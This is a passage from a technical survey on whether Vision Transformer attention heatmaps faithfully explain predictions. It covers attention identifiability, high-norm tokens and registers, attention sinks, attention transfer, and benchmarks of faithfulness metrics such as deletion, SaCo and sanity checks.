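Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights by searching one text at a time. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a transformer head has such alternatives whenever the input has sufficiently more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

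For one row of attention in ViT-B/16, the argument goes as follows. The row has 197 weights, and the head uses them to add up 197 value vectors of 64 numbers each. Let V be the matrix of value vectors and δ a row of 197 changes to the weights. The output and the total attention both stay the same if

$$\delta V=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j\delta_j=0$$

The first condition is 64 equations, one for each number in the output, and the second adds one more. That leaves at least 197 − 65 = 132 independent ways to change the weights. Weights also can't be negative, but softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so any of these changes is allowed if it is small enough.

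A smaller example shows how much the attention weights can change without changing the output. Four patches have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) both give the output (0.5, 0.5), but the first heatmap highlights the first two patches and the second highlights the last two.

This equivalence is stronger than the one in the text experiments, where the prediction only had to stay within a tolerance. Here both sets of weights give exactly the same head output, so the residual connections, feed-forward steps and later layers receive the same inputs, and every class score is identical.

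The result depends on the number of patches. A ViT with 32-pixel patches has only 50 tokens for a 224-pixel image, fewer than the 64 numbers in a value vector, so the output normally determines the weights. The output constrains the weights much less in the crisp DINO maps, which have 3,600 patches. With heads of the same size, each row of weights can change in at least 3,536 independent directions without changing the output.

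As with the text models, we can't tell from the count how far the weights can move. Brunner and colleagues note that if one token gets all the attention, there may be no alternative. ViT attention is usually far from that extreme. *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back with Uniform Attention* (2022) measured average entropies as high as 4.4 for patch tokens, compared with a maximum of about 5.3. A token that divided its attention equally among about 81 tokens would have an entropy of 4.4. With so many sizeable weights, large changes are probably possible in many heads.

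### Could the model produce the alternatives?

The usual reply to Jain and Wallace is that the model would never have computed the substituted weights. That reply applies here too. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the proof covers how a head uses its weights but not how it generates them. It also finds that identifiability depends heavily on the size of the key vectors once the softmax is included.

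A query in ViT-B/16 has 64 numbers, so if the keys stay fixed, changing the query can move the row of weights in at most 64 independent directions. Keeping the output fixed imposes 64 equations, which in general leaves no freedom to change the weights gradually. Most of the 132 directions therefore lead to weights that no query could produce.

A differently trained model could also have different keys, but it would then have to give the right outputs for every image with one set of parameters. *Attention is not not Explanation* imposed this harder requirement on text models, and some of them met it. The reply therefore narrows the set of alternatives but doesn't show that a ViT has none.

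Brunner and colleagues also propose effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the example with four patches, both sets of weights reduce to (0.17, 0.17, 0.33, 0). These numbers are unique, but they no longer add up to 1, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

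Either fix gives a single answer, but not necessarily the right one. Effective attention ranks the third patch highest, yet the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) give the same output without using that patch. As with the text models, alternative weights undermine the claim that the output required a particular attention pattern, but not the claim that the head used that pattern.

### How much of a patch is left in its token?

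Anyone who overlays late-layer attention on an image assumes that each token still represents the patch at its position, but earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens. This mixing is a smaller problem when each token retains more information about its own patch.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. For every token in every layer, they computed gradients with respect to all the input words and took each word's share of the total. The token's own word had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, a different word had the largest share for 30% of tokens.

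A learned linear map could still pick out the right word in the sentence from a last-layer token 93% of the time. The two findings are compatible because a token can consist mostly of context and still contain more of its own word than of almost any other. The texts had 58 tokens on average, so an equal share would have been 1.7%, and the 10.7% from the token's own word is about six times that.

In ViTs, tokens seem to remain similar to their own patches until late in the network. Raghu and colleagues repeated the similarity comparison described earlier on more high layers and on the very large ViT-H/14. Tokens inside the image were again most similar to the patches at their own positions, while tokens at the edge were similar to many edge patches. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also finds that features in deep layers remain local, and calls this surprising because any patch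 could influence any other.

The same paper reports that the last layer then mixes the tokens thoroughly. Its test kept the class token out of layers 1 to 11 and classified images from single patch tokens after the last layer. Accuracy was 75.75% on average across patch positions and 80.16% at the best position, which suggests that every token had received much the same information about the whole image. This seems to conflict with Raghu and colleagues' finding that single patch tokens from the upper layers classified poorly in a ViT with a class token. Differences in the models and in how the class was read out may explain the conflicting results.

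The disagreement matters less for attention maps than it seems, because the last layer's attention operates on the tokens entering that layer, before the final mixing, and both studies describe those tokens as local. The objection that tokens mix information from different positions is therefore probably weaker for a last-layer ViT map than for a BiLSTM. It still applies, because neither study measures how much of a token comes from its own patch, and a token can resemble its patch while carrying the decisive evidence from elsewhere.

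### Image models with pooled, fixed or no attention

Researchers tested whether attention was worth interpreting in text models partly by training a model that weighted all words equally. Several similar image models exist, usually built to find out what makes ViTs accurate. In *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021) replaced attention with pooling, which averages tokens and has no learned parameters. Their model, PoolFormer, consistently beat DeiT, a well-tuned ViT, on ImageNet. They conclude that the general layout of a transformer, a token-mixing step followed by a feed-forward step, contributes more than the choice of mixing step.

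A follow-up, *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022), reports that models perform reliably even when their mixing step is random or does nothing. But neither comparison isolates attention, because these models, unlike a standard ViT, also shrink the grid of tokens in stages, which itself combines neighbouring patches.

Other experiments stay closer to a plain ViT. Melas-Kyriazi (2021), in *Do You Even Need Attention?*, replaced attention with a feed-forward layer across the patches, which applies the same learned parameters to every image. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022) computed attention weights from the patches' positions only, so the weights don't depend on what the image shows. Murphy removed attention altogether, so the model in effect predicts a class from each patch and averages the predictions.

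| What replaces attention | Dataset | Accuracy | Accuracy with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer across patches | ImageNet | 74.9% | 77.9% (ViT), 79.9% (DeiT) |
| Attention based on position only | ImageNet | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| Nothing | ImageNet-100 | 69.2% | 78.2% |

The first two rows suggest that adapting the weights to the image raises accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points in models of this kind. The third suggests that communication between patches raises it by about 9 points, on an easier dataset with 100 classes. Attention therefore helps, but a network can classify most images correctly without it.

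Murphy also trained models between the two extremes by adding noise to each head's output and penalizing the model for the information that got through. Without attention, the patches of one image often predicted the equivalent of more than 50 classes. Allowing roughly one nat (about 1.4 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and allowing about one nat per patch added about 2 more. So a good part of the benefit came from very little communication, and in the most restricted models only a small fraction of patches received a significant amount of information. Attention weights can't show this, because each row sums to 1 however little information the head passes on.

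Even in an ordinary ViT, some attention may do little more than average tokens. In *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back with Uniform Attention*, replacing one head of a small ViT with a plain average over all tokens raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.9% to 80.1%. A heatmap of such a head would be flat even though the head would still be useful.

None of these experiments measures how much an ordinary trained ViT depends on its attention, because each network learned to work without it. The uniform-weights test on text has the same limitation.

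### Transferring attention to a new model

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, approached the question from the other side and asked how much a model gains from good attention patterns alone. Their teacher was a large ViT trained with MAE to reconstruct hidden parts of ImageNet images. They passed its attention to a student of the same size in two ways:

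- In Attention Copy, the student uses the teacher's attention maps for each image, in all layers and heads. It learns everything else from labelled images, starting from random parameters.
- In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own maps, and training penalises it for deviating from the teacher's. The student can then work without the teacher.

| Student | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
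| Copies the attention of an untrained ViT | 72.7% |
| Learns from scratch, without a teacher | 83.0% |
| Copies the teacher's attention | 85.1% |
| Distils the teacher's attention | 85.7% |
| Starts with all the teacher's parameters | 85.7% |

The distilled student did as well as a model that inherited all the teacher's parameters. The control with an untrained teacher shows that the benefit came from what the maps contained and that unsuitable maps do harm. When the data changed, distillation did less well than inheriting all the parameters. On the iNaturalist 2017 dataset of plants and animals, it reached 69.3%, compared with 75.9% for inheriting all the parameters and 49.7% for learning from scratch.

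This is good evidence that attention patterns carry useful information and aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a heatmap explains a prediction. The student received more than ten million attention weights per image, while the usual heatmap displays 196 numbers. Accuracy is also an average over a dataset, so it doesn't show whether the map for one photograph highlights the patches that decided its class.

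The student copied its attention maps from a teacher that fills in missing pixels and predicts no classes. The student turns these maps into a class prediction, such as "beagle", using value vectors and feed-forward steps that it learned for itself. Li and colleagues found that the students' internal features were no more similar to the fine-tuned teacher's than those of a model trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned teacher raised accuracy to 86.3%, so the two models made partly different mistakes.

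Qin and colleagues later tried 20 teachers from 11 families of ViTs. Transfer worked for seven families and failed for four: DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2. In the worst case, the student scored 5.1 points lower than one trained from scratch. The four families have components that the standard student lacked. DINOv2, for example, has LayerScale, a set of learned factors that scale what each step adds to a token. When Qin and colleagues gave the student these components, with random starting values, transfer improved accuracy for all four families.

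Unlike Li and colleagues, they describe Attention Copy as copying the parameters that compute attention rather than the maps themselves, so the two sets of copying results are hard to compare. But distillation failed for the same four families. Whether an attention pattern helps or harms therefore depends on parts of the network that attention maps don't show.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the successful teachers' last-layer attention located objects more accurately. DINO scored 79.9% and DeiT 51.6%, and attention from both transferred successfully. DINOv2 (69.8%) and CLIP (68.9%) scored between them, but their attention did not transfer successfully. How well a model's attention located objects therefore did not predict how useful that attention was to another network.

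### The missing experiment

Jain and Wallace shuffled a trained model's attention weights and searched for very different weights that gave the same prediction. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of either test on a Vision Transformer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute and the experiments that followed, but it too focuses mainly on language.

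The simplest version of the test would shuffle the class token's weights among the patches in the last layer, keep the value vectors fixed and record how much the class probabilities change. A small change could mean either that the patches have similar value vectors, as the hidden states in a BiLSTM often do, or that the class token already contained the answer before the last layer. Mean ablation of the layer's whole attention output would help to distinguish these explanations. If the prediction still barely changed, the last layer's attention and the usual heatmap would both be irrelevant to it.

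Shuffling the attention weights in every layer would test the model's routing as a whole, but a changed prediction would be hard to interpret because, after a few layers, the tokens would be unlike any in training. A search for alternative weights has a clearer starting point, since the proof by Brunner and colleagues guarantees that they exist for ViT-B/16. The search would have to establish how different the resulting heatmaps can look and whether a trained ViT could produce such weights.

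## Why do attention maps highlight empty background?

In the attention maps of many large Vision Transformers, a few patches of sky, wall or lawn are far brighter than the object in front of them. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced these spots to tokens with unusually long vectors. The class token does attend to these tokens, but they have lost much of the information about their own patches, so a bright spot doesn't mean the pixels under it mattered.

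### Where high-norm tokens appear

Darcet and colleagues measured the length, or norm, of the output tokens of DINOv2-g, a 40-layer model. Most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150, the cut-off they chose for "high-norm" tokens. In an image with 256 patches, that would be about six tokens.

These tokens began to stand out around layer 15, and only after the first third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, had them even at the Base size. The original DINO, which made attention maps popular, was an exception and had none.

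High-norm tokens mostly formed on patches that looked very similar to their neighbours. They were also more common near the borders of the image, where photographs tend to show background.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026), a replication, found high-norm tokens in other small models too, so model size alone doesn't explain them. It also found bright spots in DINOv2-L's attention maps at tokens with ordinary norms, and argues that researchers should distinguish high-attention tokens from high-norm ones. Part of this mismatch may arise because the replication measured norms after the last layer, whereas that layer computes attention from the tokens entering it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) reports that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the last layer.

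### Less about the patch, more about the image

To find out what high-norm tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict various things from a single token of DINOv2-g.

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
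| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A patch's pixels were also harder to reconstruct from its token when that token had a high norm. Yet such a token from a patch of empty sky could be used to identify the aircraft elsewhere in the picture almost as well as the class token. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

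Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed most of this in DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, where high-norm tokens were about 10 points better for predicting the class and much worse for reconstructing pixels. The loss of position information was less clear. In OpenCLIP-B, a token's exact position could be predicted slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), although the average error was larger. The pattern also didn't fully hold in Swin-S, a small Swin model, where high-norm tokens were slightly better than ordinary ones for reconstructing pixels.

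### Registers

Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the model extra tokens, called registers. These learned vectors enter the first layer alongside the patches and take part in attention, but the model discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps. The researchers used four in most experiments, which increased computation by less than 2%.

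With registers, the extreme norms moved from the patch tokens to the registers. Identifying aircraft from a register was about as accurate (71.1%) as identifying them from a high-norm patch token in the model without registers (73.3%). The remaining patch tokens contained about as much information on their position and pixels as before.

Registers raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8% and its segmentation score from 46.6 to 47.9. DeiT-III and OpenCLIP hardly changed on these two tasks. The effect was much larger on LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing tokens. Its success rate on the VOC 2007 dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP.

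The OpenCLIP result may have occurred because LOST used the model's value vectors, which didn't show the outliers visible in its queries and keys. A head can therefore attend strongly to an outlier token without passing on whatever makes it unusual.

DINOv3 also has registers. In the small model discussed earlier, they receive more than a quarter of the class token's attention in layer 11, and a map of the patches doesn't show that share.

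### A few neurons produce the outliers

Jiang and colleagues found that the long vectors in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 appear after the MLP of layer 6, and that strong attention to the same tokens follows. Fewer than ten neurons (single units inside the MLP) had consistently high activations at these positions. In DINOv2-L, fewer than 25 neurons in layer 17 did.

To test whether these "register neurons" cause the outliers, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norms and the attention moved to the chosen token. They could arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

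This also allows researchers to add registers without retraining. Jiang and colleagues appended a token of zeros and moved the outliers to it. OpenCLIP's accuracy stayed at 71.3%, and LOST's success rate with DINOv2 on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. Setting the neurons to zero instead lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to 55.6%. The outliers are therefore necessary for the model's accuracy, but they don't have to be on any particular patch.

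In another of their experiments, turning a patch's token into an outlier removed the patch's content from the prediction. CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. Such writing caused errors on 50.5% of the test images, but on only 7.5% after the researchers moved the outliers onto the writing. Covering the writing with its average colour had nearly the same effect, reducing errors to 7.6%. In OpenCLIP, the moved outliers also drew the class token's strongest attention. If CLIP behaves the same way, its attention map would be brightest over writing that no longer affects the prediction.

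Not all outlier tokens come from MLP neurons. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a robotics report, traced those in the image encoder SigLIP to the learned vectors for a few grid positions. One of these vectors had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22. Adding registers to the trained model wasn't enough to move the outliers into them, so the team also edited the model's parameters.

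### The softmax hypothesis

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) describes a similar pattern in language models, which give much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Such tokens are called attention sinks.

A common hypothesis is that sinks form because softmax weights have to add up to 1. Even if a head has nothing useful to add to a token, it still has to distribute its full weight. The simplest solution is to put most of that weight on a sink whose value vector is close to zero. If all other value vectors have a length of 5 and the sink gets 95% of the weight, the head's output has a length of at most about 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so adding it through the residual connection barely changes the token.

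Several experiments support this. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), a small model formed a sink on an artificial task when it used softmax, but not when it used ReLU, whose weights don't have to add up to 1. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) reports that outliers in language and vision models became much smaller with either a softmax that can output exact zeros or a gate that can switch off a head's output.

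However, the constraint on the total isn't the whole cause. The 2023 study of attention sinks also trained a language model whose attention weights could add up to less than 1, and that model still used its first tokens as sinks to some extent.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in DINOv2-g. Some had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, as the hypothesis predicts. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to many tokens, which the paper calls broadcasting.

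They then set the sinks' value vectors to zero in trained ViTs. This had little effect for the first kind of sink but substantially changed the final patch tokens for broadcasting sinks. When they trained a large ViT with gates, sinks of the first kind fell from 0.25 to 0 per image, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The softmax hypothesis therefore explains the first kind well, but not broadcasting sinks.

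### Memory or constant?

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, give a different account of what the outliers do. A massive activation is a single number in a token's vector that is roughly a thousand times larger than the median. The researchers found a few of these in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, but none in MAE. They appeared on different patches in different images, but always at the same positions in the vector and with nearly the same values.

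Layer normalisation removes differences in length, but tokens with one very large coordinate may still attract attention because normalisation makes them nearly identical. For example, dividing the vectors (300, 2, −1, 1) and (300, −1, 2, 0) by their lengths gives almost exactly (1, 0, 0, 0) in both cases. The patch's own content is in the small numbers, so it has almost no influence on the token's key. The keys of these tokens are therefore nearly the same in every image, and a head can learn queries that match them.

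When Sun and colleagues set the two largest activations in CLIP to zero, accuracy dropped considerably, but it barely changed when they set them to their average values. They also replaced the registers in every layer of DINOv2 models with their averages over 10,000 images, and ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. They conclude that registers supply a learned constant and don't need to collect information about the image.

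This result is compatible with the probes by Darcet and colleagues, because a register may contain enough information to identify an aircraft even though the model's prediction doesn't use it. Fesser and colleagues found something similar for broadcasting sinks. Replacing a sink's value vector with one from another image's sink caused much less disruption than replacing it with one from an ordinary token. For classification, the evidence therefore favours the view that these tokens act as a constant rather than as a memory, though other tasks might still use the stored information.

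Researchers still don't know why training produces these tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report that massive activations and attention sinks in language models are separate phenomena that tend to occur together because the models normalise tokens before each step. When the researchers changed that design, the two stopped occurring together. ViT-B/16 also normalises tokens before each step, but the researchers tested only language models.

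### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

Papers often call attention maps from models with registers more interpretable, but they usually measure this by how well the maps match objects, which tests plausibility. Even on this test, the results conflict. Jiang and colleagues compared last-layer attention with object outlines and found less overlap for DINOv2 trained with registers (33.9%) than for the ordinary version (38.3%). Nozawa and colleagues, whose comparison appeared earlier, found slightly more overlap with registers.

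Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are only a symptom. They scored each patch by the similarity between its final token and the class token, and checked how often the top-scoring patch was on the object. It was in 42.7% of images for a ViT, 41.5% for a ViT with registers and 68.4% for a ResNet. The original DINO reached only 45.3%, although it has no high-norm tokens. They propose that training with one label per image lets background tokens absorb information about the object, which they call "lazy aggregation". Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a small ViT raised the share of top-scoring patches on the object from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

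They also covered the top-scoring patches in the input image. Accuracy didn't fall even when more than half of the patches were covered, but it dropped sharply when the lowest-scoring patches were covered instead. This shows that the predictions didn't depend on the pixels in the top-scoring patches, though Shi and colleagues take it as support for their view that ViTs rely on background patches. The model may still use tokens at those positions to hold information from elsewhere, and other tokens may be able to take over that role. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when researchers mask the tokens with extreme norms, other tokens take on the high norms and the attention. Shi and colleagues' scores measure similarity rather than attention, so the experiment doesn't directly test attention maps.

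*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Removing an image token that acted as a sink changed the attention map but left the answers nearly the same, so the bright spot at that token was little guide to what the answers depended on.

Removing the spots therefore corrects one known error in attention maps, but it doesn't show that the remaining bright patches matter. The cleaner map can even be a less complete record of what a head attended to, because it leaves out the registers. Adding registers without retraining barely changes OpenCLIP's accuracy, so researchers could test the maps directly. They could make maps with and without registers, cover the highest-ranked patches from each map in the same images, and see which map better predicts the fall in the class score.

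## Which heatmaps pass tests of faithfulness?

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a trained ViT, so every test of faithfulness can only check for something that a faithful heatmap should lead to. The most common test hides the patches that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. The tests make different assumptions, and the same heatmap can do well on one and badly on another.

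### Removing and restoring patches

A deletion test removes patches one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures the area under the curve of the model's output, so a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Papers don't use these names consistently. *DAVE* (2026) describes a deletion test that removes the least important pixels first, so a high score is good. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removes patches in both orders and reports the difference between the two areas. Readers can't compare numbers from different papers without checking each paper's procedure.

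When a deletion test removes a patch, something has to fill the gap, and a photograph with black squares is unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may collapse because the image looks strange, whatever the missing patches contained, but the test assumes that only the lost information matters. The test is also a poor check of the lower ranks, because it removes those patches only after nearly all the others.

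The scores depend on the model as well as the heatmap. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested ViTs after removing most of their parameters and retraining them. Relevance maps then beat random ones on insertion by a wider margin, but the insertion score divided by the model's confidence in the intact image fell. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports that rollout on a very small ViT had less than half the deletion score of Grad-CAM on two families of convolutional networks. Both the heatmap method and the model differed, so the low score could come from a faithful heatmap or from a model whose predictions are easily disrupted by missing pixels.

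### Correlation, location and stability

Faithfulness Correlation masks small random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total heatmap score with the change in the model's output. The test relies on the output changing measurably when so few pixels are masked. A common setting masks 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of a 224 by 224 image.

The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. A stricter measure, the energy-based pointing game, computes what share of the heatmap's total score lies inside the object's exact outline. Both assume that the model relies on the object, which isn't true in the earlier example of ships and water. They also favour heatmaps that are bright in the middle. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues found that a blurred spot at the centre, drawn without using the image, beat every attribution method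 on two other measures of overlap with the object.

Max-Sensitivity adds small random changes to the image and records the largest resulting change in the heatmap. Lower values are better, on the assumption that nearly identical images should have nearly identical explanations. A method that returned the same heatmap for every image would get a perfect score of 0.

### Randomising the model

A heatmap that explains a model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this in two ways. One replaces the learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The other trains a model on random labels, so it can't learn anything meaningful about the classes. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

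According to Chaszczewicz, only two of the methods tested in 2018 fully passed. For most of the methods, the heatmap of a handwritten 0 looked similar whether the model was trained on correct or random labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, whose heatmaps looked similar even after every layer had been randomised.

Passing a sanity check is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it, and failing isn't always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

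*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) applied the parameter check to DeiT-small. It randomised the attention modules from the last layer backwards, and its own heatmaps deteriorated. Attention-based heatmaps are almost certain to pass this version of the check, because it randomises the parameters that produce the attention weights. Randomising only the classifier would be a harder test for them, because every prediction would change while raw attention and rollout stayed exactly the same.

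### Comparing groups of pixels with SaCo

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, argue that a heatmap's scores should also indicate how much more one region matters than another. Their measure, SaCo, works as follows:

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. Let s be the total score of a group.
2. Replace one group at a time with the image's average colour, leaving the rest intact, and record the drop in the predicted class's probability.
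3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also causes at least as large a drop, add the difference between their scores. Otherwise, subtract it.
4. Divide the result by the sum of all the differences.

Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The pairs contribute +3, +5 and −2, so SaCo is (3 + 5 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. SaCo ranges from −1 to 1, and random scores give 0 on average.

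SaCo tests low-scoring groups directly because it removes each group from an otherwise complete image. By contrast, when Wu and colleagues removed pixels cumulatively from a photograph of a linnet, losing the top 30% lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, even when the ranking was random. Across three datasets, random heatmaps often did about as well as advanced methods on four older measures, and sometimes better, but scored close to 0 on SaCo.

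The older tests can sometimes distinguish real heatmaps from random ones. *Sparse but Not Simpler* found that relevance maps of an unpruned ViT scored 0.20 higher than random maps on insertion, averaged over 2,000 images. Results depend on the version of the test, so a paper that reports deletion or insertion scores should include a random heatmap for comparison.

The table gives the SaCo scores of seven methods on ImageNet, averaged over three ViTs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the photograph. ATTCAT is another class-specific method for transformers.

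| Heatmap | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMM | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With ten groups, multiplying last-layer attention by its class gradients raised the score from 0.18 to 0.38. Using all layers instead of only the last raised it less, from 0.18 to 0.25 without gradients and from 0.38 to 0.46 with them.

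The number of groups can change the ranking. ATTCAT was level with last-layer attention when there were five groups and nearly level with TransMM when there were twenty. SaCo's penalty also doesn't depend on how large a violation is. If removing a low-scoring group lowers the probability by only 0.001 more than removing a high-scoring one, the penalty is the same as for a difference of 0.5. And since SaCo removes one group at a time, it can miss redundant evidence, as in the earlier example of the two eyes.

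### Grad-CAM on a Vision Transformer

Grad-CAM, the lowest scorer in that table, was designed for convolutional networks. On a ViT, it treats each coordinate of the patch tokens' vectors as a feature that has one value per patch. If A is the value of feature k at patch i, y is the class logit and N is the number of patches, then

$$\alpha_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ik}},\qquad M_i=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_{ik}\Big)$$

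Each feature gets one weight α, its average gradient over all patches. A patch's score M is the weighted sum of its feature values, with negative totals set to zero. If one feature has a weight of 0.5 and the values 2, 0 and 1 at three patches, and another has a weight of −0.4 and the values 0, 3 and 1, the patches score 1, 0 and 0.1.

Averaging the gradients across patches makes the heatmap smoother, but a patch can then score highly because it contains a feature that matters elsewhere in the image, even if changing that patch wouldn't affect the logit. HiResCAM, a variant, avoids this by multiplying each feature by its gradient at the same patch.

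Users also have to choose a layer. In a model with a class token, the final patch tokens don't affect the logit, so common software reads the tokens as they enter the last layer. This is one of several choices in use, and *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* examines this ambiguity.

### Thirteen methods on eight backbones

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar and colleagues, August 2026) benchmarks 13 attribution methods on eight image models, or backbones, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with object outlines. The table shows selected results for ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the class score is high. Grad-CAM++ is a version of Grad-CAM with more complicated weights.

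| Heatmap | Highest point inside the object's box | Share of score inside the outline | Max-Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.19 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |
| Random | about 0.6 | 0.18 | – |

The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point scores about 0.6, and rollout scores barely higher. The object's outline is a stricter test than its box. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score of 1.00, but only 51% of the heatmap's total score lay on the object. Swin-B's final grid has 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, and a heatmap that coarse can peak on a large central object without following the object's shape.

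Rollout's heatmaps change the least in the benchmark when the image changes, partly because they are nearly flat and have little detail that could change. Rollout averages over heads and adds the same identity matrix in every layer, and both steps tend to flatten the heatmaps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* similarly notes that a convolutional network's stable heatmaps might consistently highlight the same irrelevant region.

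The size of rollout's lead is also uncertain. When the researchers reimplemented Grad-CAM and tested it on 100 images, its average Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94. Grad-CAM++ was unstable in both versions. Computing its weights requires dividing by a sum of second and third derivatives, which can come close to zero when every token influences every other. In the rerun, its median Max-Sensitivity was 2.0, but one image reached 523.

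Methods that ranked well on one backbone often ranked differently on another. The researchers ranked the methods by pointing score on each backbone, and the average correlation between these rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. The backbones also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not be the only cause.

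Faithfulness Correlation did not distinguish between the methods (p = 0.57). Much of this follows from using only 20 maskings per image. With so few, correlations between unrelated quantities scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23, and the observed spread was 0.22 to 0.25.

However, chance would move an average over 1,000 images by only about 0.007, and one average reached 0.085. Either the measure contains some signal after all, or these averages come from fewer images than stated. The *HiLRP* paper contains most of the same pointing scores and gives 100 images for its full comparison, which would make the chance variation about 0.023. The two papers also give different pointing scores for AttnLRP on this model, 0.83 and 0.78.

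A related measure, Faithfulness Estimate, removes pixels in ranked order. On ViT-B/16, rollout scored lowest (−0.120) and RISE scored highest (0.089), but RISE computes its heatmap by masking, which gives it an advantage on a masking test. After correction for multiple comparisons, the differences between methods weren't statistically significant on this measure either (p = 0.055).

The benchmark converts negative scores to positive ones before testing, which disadvantages methods such as AttnLRP that use negative scores for evidence against the class. The researchers could run rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16, so the comparison across backbones excludes both methods.

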